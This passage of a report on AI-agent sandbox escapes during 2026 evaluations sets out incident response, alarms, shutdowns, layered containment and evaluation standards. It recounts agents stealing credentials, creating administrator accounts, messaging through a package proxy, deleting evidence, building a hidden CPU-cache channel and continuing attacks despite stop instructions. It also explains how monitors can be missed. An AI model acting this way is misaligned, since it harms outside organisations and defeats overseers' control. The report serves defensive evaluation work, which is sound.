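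OpenAI had a harder task, because it was running far more agents and they had taken over parts of its own infrastructure. Agents had used the package proxy so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, and responders discovered the compromise while restoring it on 5 July. They repaired the service, but agents were online again by 8 July. No alert led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, from 11 to 13 July. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

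The delay on 19 July also caused harm. Agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. They took control of a host 76 minutes later and created another administrator account within the following hour. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of internal models involved in those runs, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A developer can avoid having to search for remaining versions by keeping a register of where every version of a model is running.

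### Why the June alert did not stop the test

OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep of 27 June to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has not published their reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the sweep seemed normal once they knew its source, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to find and exploit flaws.

That explanation did not cover everything the responders had found. Agents were also using the package proxy as a message board and as a route to other systems, neither of which was part of the task. An internal team had observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or did not understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

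A list of expected activity would have let the staff on call check whether the test allowed an event, instead of having to judge whether it looked like an attack. Before a run, the evaluator writes down which machines the agent may scan or attack, which services it may use and how, which credentials it needs, and how much traffic to expect. The monitoring system then compares each event with the list. A port sweep of the practice target is expected, but the same sweep aimed at the package proxy or at another team's machines raises an alarm.

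The list has to be specific, because an entry such as "network scanning" would have covered the June sweep. The evaluator should also store it where agents cannot change it. Even with a good list, the evaluator cannot detect harm done through permitted access, as in AISI's case, unless the list also specifies what agents may do at each destination.

### What an alarm is worth

The declared list matters because real escapes are rare compared with attack-like behaviour. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds in 10 of 10,000 runs. A detector that looks for any attack-like behaviour might catch 9 of those 10 but also flag 5% of the normal runs. A detector that uses the declared list might still catch 9 but flag only 0.1% of the normal runs.

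| | Any attack-like behaviour | Only undeclared behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 500 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1.8% | 47% |
| Staff time, at 30 minutes per alarm | About 250 hours | About 10 hours |

Without the list, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 98% of the time, and would miss every escape.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the model and the task. At Irregular's reported rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, an alarm from the detector without a list would be real less than 0.2% of the time. At the rate in AISI's July evaluation (10 of 122 runs), it would be real about 62% of the time. Staff who learned to discount alarms while testing weaker models may therefore dismiss real ones when testing stronger models.

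### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

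The important change is that an evaluation now continues after an alert only if staff can show that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Staff could not have met the new standard on 27 June, because the activity was real. On 19 July, an hour for notice and review would have led to a pause by 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets or took over the host. This assumes that the deadlines also apply to alerts from infrastructure monitoring, although OpenAI describes them mainly in connection with monitors that read a model's reasoning.

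Such a rule only works if false alarms are uncommon. If staff miss the deadline for clearing one alarm in ten, the example's 509 alarms without a declared list cause about 51 pauses, compared with about two for the 19 alarms with a list. A team that faces dozens of needless pauses will be tempted to clear alarms without much investigation.

OpenAI also reports that, in retrospect, its current reasoning monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Other evidence suggests that evaluators should not rely on such monitors alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to its July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model had reasoned its way to a false justification for its actions. They also replayed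 AISI's incident with several models and simulated tools. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Network and identity alarms are useful here because they do not depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

### Making the stop work

A shutdown has to act on the machines, because an agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 an edited summary of its earlier work and let it resume the simulated task. They added 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, and the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A model might give more weight to an order from the user than to one in a summary, but an evaluator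 who can disconnect the sandbox has no reason to rely on the model obeying.

OpenAI is developing tools that stop evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. Such tools require the operator to label every run when it starts. Responders can then stop all runs of one benchmark, or everything that uses one model, without finding each machine. The shutdown controls should run under a separate account that no evaluation credential can access. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a whole cluster, so they could have accessed any shutdown controls inside it.

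Some alarms justify an automatic stop. If an agent uses a decoy credential or reaches the internet from an offline sandbox, the system can cut the sandbox's network connection, cancel its credentials and freeze its virtual machine before anyone reviews the alert. Staff can review less certain signals, such as unusually heavy traffic, first. Freezing is less disruptive than ending the run, since an agent stopped by a false alarm can continue afterwards. Its network connections may still drop or its credentials expire during the freeze, which could affect its score.

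Reviewing commands before they run can stop an escape even earlier. In Codex, OpenAI has a second model check actions that require elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. In a security test, however, the reviewer would also need the declared list, or it would block much of the assigned work.

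Ending a run and deleting its sandbox does not remove what the agent has placed elsewhere, such as programs in a supporting service, accounts on outside websites and copied credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. They deleted the administrator account from the previous afternoon more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

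### Keeping the evidence

The quickest way to stop an agent is to delete its sandbox, but this also destroys the evidence. Freezing the virtual machine instead preserves its disk and memory, which may contain keys or programs that the agent never saved to disk. Agents can also delete evidence themselves. On 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents removed virtual disks and other resources they had created. Logs should therefore go continuously to a store that accepts new entries but lets no one change old ones.

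*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping network records and transcripts detailed enough to identify a violation promptly. Investigators need both to connect a run with a particular victim, because transcripts show what the agent was trying to do and network records show what reached systems outside the sandbox.

The volume of material to review can be very large. NeuralTrust reports that AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from its 122 runs, or about 1,700 per run. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Hugging Face used AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reports that the safeguards of leading commercial models blocked some of the company's analysis. Evaluators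 should therefore arrange in advance for a model that will read attack logs, preferably one they can run on their own machines.

Transcripts may also contain working credentials and details about real people. For their joint investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a small group read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive information.

### Telling the people affected

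Whether or not the law requires it, telling affected organisations early lets them replace stolen credentials and remove what an agent left behind. It can also help the evaluator understand the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its systems, and had seen the address of OpenAI's package proxy while investigating. The two companies had been investigating the same attack separately, and found the connection within a day by comparing their findings.

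AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report. GitHub helped remove the material and inform the users the agent had contacted, some of whom AISI might have had trouble reaching itself. Material on an outside service is evidence as well as a danger, so an evaluator should copy it before asking the service to delete it. OpenAI did this with the files on the storage service its agents had used.

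Evaluators can notify affected organisations before they have a full explanation. According to a timeline in Onyx Digital's blog post *evaluations never sealed*, Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Three days is short compared with the months that Google took, but an exposed password can be misused within minutes. The first message can give just the period, the network addresses involved and the credentials to replace, with details to follow.

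An evaluator can also use the public records for its network addresses to list a security contact who answers at any hour, so that an outsider who notices an attack can report it directly. That could have helped in AISI's case, where a stranger recognised the malicious code but had no obvious way to know that a government institute was running the agent.

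## How much protection several layers give

Alarms and shutdowns limit the damage after an agent gets past a barrier, while defence in depth reduces the chance that it gets past every barrier. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends this layered approach for AI safety in general, on the grounds that no single technique is dependable enough.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the case for layering is that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their failure rates. When layers share a weakness, the true chance can be a thousand times higher than that product.

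### Three layers with a shared weakness

Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox has three layers and each fails in 1% of attempts to get past it. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a stolen administrator password. Engineers calculate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail. For n layers that each fail with probability p:

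chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With these numbers, the chance that all three layers fail together is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so adding more layers with the same weakness barely helps. Two layers would fail together 1.08 times in a thousand attempts, and three would fail together 1.00 times. But halving β would halve the risk.

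A β of 10% is within the range for industrial safety systems. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the IEC 61508 standard leads to values of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements (the parts that carry out the safety action). These values describe equipment that fails by accident. An agent may search for a single weakness that lets it through several layers, so β could be much higher in a sandbox.

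Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Suppose that nine out of ten attempts are weak and have a 0.1% chance of beating each layer, while the tenth is strong and has a 9.1% chance. Each layer fails 1% of the time on average, but all three layers fail in about 75 attempts per million, instead of the one per million expected if they failed independently.

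### The effect of many runs

Evaluators run agents hundreds or thousands of times. If the chance of an escape in one run is P, the chance of at least one escape in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − P)^N. The table applies this formula to 1,200 runs of the illustrative three-layer sandbox, roughly the number of agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All three layers fail in one run | At least one such failure in 1,200 runs |
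|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 70% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 99.8% |

Even with the lowest β in the IEC range, the chance of an escape over the whole series is about 6%.

The calculation treats each run as a new chance to find an existing flaw. If it is instead uncertain whether the flaw exists, but any run would find it if it did, 1,200 runs are no riskier than one. Large programs almost certainly contain flaws, so more runs usually mean more risk.

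Even the 70% figure is too low if runs learn from one another, because each can continue where an earlier one stopped. If three fully independent layers each fail in 1% of attempts, isolated runs would need a million attempts on average to get through all three, while runs that pass on their progress would need 100 for each layer, or 300 in total.

OpenAI's agents built on each other's work. OpenAI reports that when agents reached the internet through the package proxy in May, they relied partly on information from the message board.

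Erasing shared storage prevents only some of this learning. In training, OpenAI rewarded some agents for tasks they had solved by exploiting off-limits infrastructure. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to July's main model. Later copies of a model can therefore start with better escape skills even if no notes survive.

### Measured independence

Researchers have begun to measure how often layers fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that approve or block an agent's proposed actions. One filter used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

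Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, so when one judge failed, the other also failed about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4% and one judge alone missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

A filter's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it added to a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but a stack of the rules and three judges caught no more dangerous actions than before. The judges had already caught nearly everything that the new rules did.

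These results support combining different kinds of protection, but no adversary in the experiment adapted to the filters. Rashidi describes another study in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. Fixed rules may therefore add much less protection against an agent trying to get past them.

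### Shared causes in real designs

Rausand and Lundteigen attribute a shared failure to a root cause, such as a software flaw, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. Their examples of coupling factors include shared hardware, software, staff, procedures and location. An evaluator can look for these factors by asking, for each pair of layers, what single event would defeat both.

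| Two layers | What could defeat both | What the second layer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM and a firewall on its host | A flaw in the host's kernel | An agent that controls only the microVM |
| MicroVM and a gateway on another machine | An administrator account with rights over both | An agent that controls the host |
| Two package proxies from one vendor | A flaw in the vendor's code | A wrong setting on one proxy |
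| Two AI monitors | An action that both models misjudge | Part of what the first monitor misses |
| Fixed rules and an AI monitor | Misleading text in the proposed action | Most of what the first layer misses, if the agent has not adapted |

The gateway in the second row is independent of the microVM only while the agent has no administrator rights. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked a direct connection from an agent that controlled its virtual machine, but the agent then bypassed them through flaws in the package proxy. Ten days later, agents with administrator rights over the cluster created new entry points from the internet.

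**Identity and configuration.** Agents with those rights also obtained tokens for OpenAI's identity service, its secrets store and the platform that automatically builds and tests software for the research environment. A single harmful change could weaken sandboxes, firewalls and monitors together if one such platform installs the settings for all of them, or if engineers keep those settings in a shared repository. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using separate administrator accounts for each layer and requiring a second person to approve changes.

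The sandbox taxonomy that TechRadar describes scores seven layers separately, including computing, network and credentials, so good scores would not reveal a dependency that the layers share. Several layers could each be impossible to bypass from inside the sandbox, yet someone with access to a single operator account could disable them all.

Running the same product twice does not protect against flaws in that product. OpenAI had a second installation of Artifactory, its package proxy, and agents were exchanging messages there by 17 June. Different products can also have the same flaw if they share code. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's testing agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression library, that affects Node.js and Bun, which run server programs, and Envoy, which relays network traffic. An operator who placed Envoy in front of a Node.js service might have counted them as two barriers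 even though both contained the same flaw.

*OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs on the same server to exchange made-up secrets without a network connection or shared writable files. The agents succeeded by using the processor's cache, a small fast memory. One agent pushed selected data out of the cache, and the other measured how long the data took to reload, with fast and slow readings serving as a code. Most of the channels OpenAI tested were slow and hard to use, and in most cases it had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol. Separate microVMs on one server are therefore still useful barriers, but runs that must never communicate need separate servers.

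An alarm and an automatic stop count as one layer of protection, because neither helps without the other. If each failed independently 1% of the time, the pair would fail about 2% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if either were enough alone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes such a failure at OpenAI on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, so the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

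### Testing the layers

Engineers can test a layer only if they have stated what it must prevent. A test can disprove specific security properties, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet through any service" or "no workload can change its own firewall rules", but "the sandbox is secure" is too vague to test. OpenAI calls these specific properties invariants and wants AI agents to continuously try to break them.

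Such checks are needed after every change. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. For example, if engineers make ten changes a week and each has a 0.5% chance of opening a gap, the chance of at least one gap in a year is about 93%. A layer can also change without any action by the operator. In Yang's experiment, 50 of the 112 batches of requests to one judge were answered by a different model version from the one Yang had requested. Evaluators therefore also need scheduled checks and a record of which model version each monitor used.

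In fault injection, testers deliberately disable a component, such as a layer of defence, to see whether the rest of the system still works. Some of OpenAI's tests assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, avoided the monitors and taken control of its host. The agent then tried to reach the internet from the host.

This method makes it practical to test the outer layers. Suppose again that each of three layers fails in 1% of attempts. An agent that starts inside the sandbox reaches the third layer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators would need about 3 million attempts to test the third layer 300 times, but only 300 if they started the agent just inside that layer.

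If a layer withstands 300 independent attempts, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Testing three layers separately takes 900 attempts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, and at that price 900 attempts would cost about $150,000. Testing whether the complete stack fails less than once in a million attempts would take 3 million attempts without a failure and cost about $500 million.

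Testing each layer separately does not show that the layers are independent. Testers can make these tests more informative by giving the agent everything it would have gained by breaking the earlier layers, including any credentials stored on the host. If those credentials let the agent through the next layer, the two layers share a weakness.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of the July attack with its newer monitors in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This is good evidence that the monitors would have recognised the July attack, but OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like. A replay also needs to include the shutdown, because that was the part that failed in September.

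A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Outsiders may question assumptions that the builders share. OpenAI has worked with CAISI to find and fix flaws in its agent products. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff in testing its defences. The researchers would bring different expertise but use OpenAI's own models, so they would be only partly independent of the staff.

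In August, OpenAI planned tools for automated red teaming that would use its own models to regularly test software components, supporting services and configuration. By October, it had teams of agents attacking isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them code and configuration details, which makes the tests stricter than if the agents had to discover everything themselves. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. In November, OpenAI said it was running such tests continuously.

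Ghanem argues that a model used to test a system may overlook the same flaws as a related model that built or defended it, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured across all three roles. Engineers can check for shared blind spots by planting flaws from an independent source. If the tester misses the builder's own flaws more often than the planted ones, it probably shares the builder's blind spots.

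Testing a sandbox with a model closely related to the agent it must contain can also be an advantage, because two models from the same developer are likely to try similar escape routes. It is probably best to attack the sandbox with the developer's strongest model together with other companies' models, conventional tools and human experts.

### What the tests cannot show

A clean result shows only that the attackers who took part found nothing with the time and methods they had. It is weak evidence that the sandbox would hold against a later model that is better at finding flaws. The July incident involved an internal model that few people had used, so tests with an already released model might have missed what the internal model could do.

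Tests on a copy can also miss problems that may exist only in the real environment, such as a forgotten server or an old credential. Evaluators can reduce this risk by building both from the same configuration, but then any mistakes in the configuration appear in both. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers he reviewed assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the rules. An automated check that every rule is in force will still pass if one of those rules permits a dangerous connection.

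OpenAI's hidden-channel tests prove that communication through shared hardware is possible, but they don't show how often an agent would discover the channel without help.

### What layers cost

Adding layers interrupts more legitimate work, because any layer can wrongly block a run. If each layer wrongly blocked 1% of runs, three independent layers would block about 3% and ten would block almost 10%. These interruptions can lower a model's score, as can restrictions that remove tools a real attacker would have. Evaluators can estimate this effect by running a set of harmless tasks with and without each layer.

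Testing the layers takes computing power and staff away from research. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI was also responding to signs that its next model might reach its highest cyber-risk level, so the delay was not due only to improving the sandboxes.

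In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow model releases. A developer may find the delay hard to accept if its competitors skip these precautions. But an escape can also stop research, as OpenAI's pauses after the July and September incidents showed.

### Whether more layers add more flaws

A serious objection to simply adding more layers is that each one contains code, settings and often credentials, so it can introduce flaws of its own. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. They also recommend simpler designs to avoid hidden connections between components.

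Whether an extra layer is worth its complexity depends on what an agent gains by breaking it. Suppose agents escape in one of every 1,000 runs, and a new layer would stop 90% of these escapes, leaving one in every 10,000 runs. If flaws in the new layer let agents escape another way in more than 9 of every 10,000 runs, the sandbox would be less safe than before.

An agent that gets through a small firewall on a separate machine is usually little better off than it would have been without the firewall, provided that the firewall can only filter the sandbox's traffic. A monitoring program with administrator rights on every host is more dangerous, because an agent that takes it over gains access to all of those hosts. Evaluators can often avoid this problem by giving monitors read-only access and storing their credentials elsewhere.

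Some protections make the system simpler. Removing a service's internet connection, deleting an unused function or withdrawing a credential adds no code for an agent to attack, so these changes should come before adding any new security product.

### Matching layers to the model

A layer's failure rate depends on the agent trying to get past it. If a stronger model raises the illustrative failure rate of each layer from 1% to 10%, three independent layers fail together once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a million. With a β of 10%, the rate of all three failing together rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in 93. An evaluator therefore has to reconsider the layers before each much stronger model arrives, even if the environment hasn't changed.

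An evaluator can choose an acceptable risk for a whole series of tests and divide it among the runs. To keep the chance of an escape below 1% over 1,200 independent runs, the chance per run must be below about one in 120,000. In the example with a β of 10%, the chance per run is about 120 times too high. Cutting the series to 120 runs would lower the overall risk from 70% to 11%, which is still too high, so the evaluator would also have to remove causes of failure that the layers share. Nobody can measure the true rates this precisely, but evaluators can use the calculation to identify designs that would be inadequate even under favourable assumptions.

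An offline microVM and basic monitoring may be enough for a weak model on routine programming tasks. A new model with strong hacking skills and its safeguards switched off needs protections that do not share a host, an administrator account or a supplier of critical software. Evaluators should also run it fewer times at once and prevent the runs from passing information to each other.

OpenAI varies its protections by stage of development. During training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on controls in the product. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Capability can also rise within a stage, so evaluators need to repeat containment tests when a model in training becomes markedly better at finding or exploiting flaws.

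## Standards proposed for evaluation infrastructure

Evaluators who have to match protections to each new model need an agreed measure of how much protection is enough, and several organisations have proposed such measures. The proposals that deal directly with sandboxes are voluntary, and the laws that bind AI developers are aimed mainly at other risks.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol and playbook

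AISI published a sandboxing protocol alongside its plugins for Inspect, its testing software. Nobody outside the institute has to follow it. AISI classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how well the environment keeps an agent from escaping to the host or damaging it.
- **Network:** which outside systems the agent can contact, including the internet.

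Separate axes make it harder to overlook a weak protection because another is strong. They also let an evaluator loosen restrictions on the axis a task depends on and tighten the others. For example, a programming task needs code execution but often no network access, while a web-research task may need network access but no code execution.

AISI wants the protocol to support case-by-case decisions by the senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead. The result depends on their judgement and on how recently they decided. For example, AISI left internet access open in its July 2026 tests because of a decision it had made when models were weaker. If approvals lapsed whenever a stronger model arrived, the two would have to decide again.

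UK AISI's newer guide, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, covers both the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, divided into five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "Isolate" is containment matched to the risk of the work. "Connect" handles researchers' calls to model providers, so an organisation can audit them and control their cost. "Run" is the platform researchers work from, and "Scale" provides the computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

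AISI wrote the playbook for anyone who builds evaluations, from a single researcher to an organisation starting from nothing. Users can adopt any component without the rest, which makes it easy to begin but also means a small team could adopt the testing framework and postpone the isolation.

### One environment on the three axes

OpenAI's research environment, as the company described it in October and November 2026, is one example. The table compares it with AISI's July tests, using plain descriptions instead of numbered levels.

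| Axis | OpenAI, since October 2026 | AISI's tests, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Loose: browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments | Loose: agents could run code and download more tools |
| Host | Strict: limited privileges inside a virtual machine | Strict: virtual machines |
| Network | Strict: cached web pages, no live internet, contact only with approved agents | Loose: open internet |

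The tooling is loose in both cases because the tasks require it, so containment has to come from the other two axes. OpenAI's host isolation is strict, but it would be stricter if each virtual machine ran on a dedicated computer.

The network is harder to rate. OpenAI designed the environment to be offline, but its attacking agents still gained some internet access through supporting services. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened its network rules and told the vendors, according to Business Standard. Before those repairs, an evaluator would have rated the network closed based on its design but partly open based on the test results. The rating based on test results is the one that matters for safety. Because it can go out of date, it should include the date and name the model that carried out the attack.

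The three axes also leave out a good deal, including whether runs share credentials and how quickly staff would notice an escape. Two environments could get identical ratings even if one gave every run its own credential and the other shared one among many runs.

### A score for each of seven layers

A community project called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy fills some of these gaps. Its contributors published it in March 2026, and the community is still reviewing it. TechRadar's opinion piece on the July escape lists its seven layers:

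1. compute isolation, which separates the agent's code from the host
2. limits on processor time, memory and disk space
3. the boundary around files
4. the boundary around the network
5. credentials and other secrets
6. control over destructive or unauthorised actions
7. logging and audit

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, on the scale described earlier, and a granularity score from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can set the limits. A sandbox with no network device, for example, gets a strength score of 4 for its network boundary. Tags show which operating systems and infrastructure a product needs.

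The project also has rules for particular threats. For example, data theft counts as addressed only if the layers for files, the network and credentials all score at least 2. The contributors have scored 26 products and supply a program that users can run to check the claims on a running sandbox.

The opinion piece applies the taxonomy to OpenAI's July environment, using only public information. It gives the network boundary a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. Control over actions also gets a 0 or 1, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards. Compute isolation, resource limits and the file boundary could not be scored for lack of detail, and the piece concludes that nobody could mark data theft as addressed. The credential score is enough to fail the rule, whatever the missing scores are.

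That credential score rested on weak evidence, because the writer inferred it from credentials that agents stole from Hugging Face, a different organisation. OpenAI's later report is better evidence for a low score, because it describes a shared credential that let many workloads write to the package store.

When several products protect one sandbox, the taxonomy's users take the highest score at each layer. This works if an agent has to get through every product in turn, but not if each product guards a different route. Suppose a sandbox has no direct internet connection, which deserves a 4, but can use a package proxy whose limits deserve a 2. The agent will choose the proxy, so the network boundary as a whole should score 2.

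The scores also rate each mechanism without considering its condition. A microVM gets a 4 for compute isolation whether or not its operator has installed the latest fixes, and OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from virtual machines. The writer acknowledges that no layer covers responses after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing credentials, and that the logging score ignores how fast a warning reaches a person. Almost all the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

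Of these proposals, the taxonomy still comes closest to measuring a single sandbox. The better-known alternatives have other purposes. The security organisation OWASP publishes lists of threats to AI agents and ways to reduce them, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attack techniques. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation manages risk in general. A Cloud Security Alliance framework rates how much an agent may do without a person, from "Intern" to "Principal".

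### Agreements between developers and outside evaluators

The most detailed proposal for outside testing appeared two months before the July incidents. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. The rows of their Access–Risk Matrix list what an outside evaluator might be able to use, such as the model's answers, its weights or the computers it runs on. The columns list security risks, such as theft of the model or stolen credentials.

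A risk is high if the attack would be much harder without a given kind of access, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it helps little. For example, permission to change a model's weights creates a high risk of tampering. Permission only to ask the model questions creates a medium risk of theft, because a rival could train a copy on the answers.

The row most relevant to sandboxes covers the tools and network connections around the model. In it, Hurel and colleagues see a medium risk that outside content will contain hidden instructions for the model, and a high risk that a backdoor in a connected tool will give an attacker lasting access.

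The protections in the matrix mainly defend a model against people. Misbehaviour by the model itself is mentioned but set aside. Sandboxes are listed only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). None of the columns covers a case like Irregular's, in which a model under test attacked a stranger's website.

Several of their protections would nevertheless suit an agreement about sandboxes. They propose credentials that expire automatically, a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access, and a contractual duty to report breaches. They make the developer responsible for every technical measure, which would need to change for sandboxes because an outside evaluator often runs the machines. They also leave the numbers to each contract, such as how many hours evaluators would have to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities.

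On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of outside testing. The review was to cover scope, isolation, how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, how it handles requests to lower a model's safeguards, and its rules for credentials and incident notices. OpenAI also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers. The announcement is a useful list of what a contract should settle, but it sets no thresholds for evaluators to meet.

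Irregular has promised standards for internet access in its white paper on secure evaluations. One of its first lessons is that developers and evaluators should agree beforehand on how to share sensitive evidence, such as transcripts. It has also set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record, objected that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the changes and set no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. OpenAI's August announcement has much the same weakness, since the company said only that the review will happen "in the coming weeks".

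Government institutes have focused more on measurement quality. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators. It covers the steps of an evaluation, from choosing what to test to drawing out the model's full abilities. Better methods for the last step make isolation more important, because an agent could also use the abilities they draw out against its sandbox.

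### Safety cases for containment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the system. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI and wrote that the conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It estimated that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

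For a sandbox, the argument starts from a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "an agent that reaches the internet will be cut off within 20 minutes". The evaluator divides the claim into steps and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's figures from autumn 2026 allow a rough attempt:

| Step | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors raise an alert | The incident of 20 September | Up to 15 minutes |
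| A person responds | The same incident | 3 minutes |
| The person orders a stop | None; assumed to be immediate | 0 minutes |
| The model stops producing output | OpenAI's figure for its new stop control | Up to 35 seconds |

The total is just under 19 minutes, assuming the stop control works, unlike the automatic stop that failed in September. The new control, which OpenAI calls the "Control Room", is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research project having its own way to stop them.

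Two of the times in this argument come from a single incident, and no evidence supports its third step. Nineteen minutes may also be too long, given how quickly OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts in June.

In September, OpenAI proposed a version of this approach for its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

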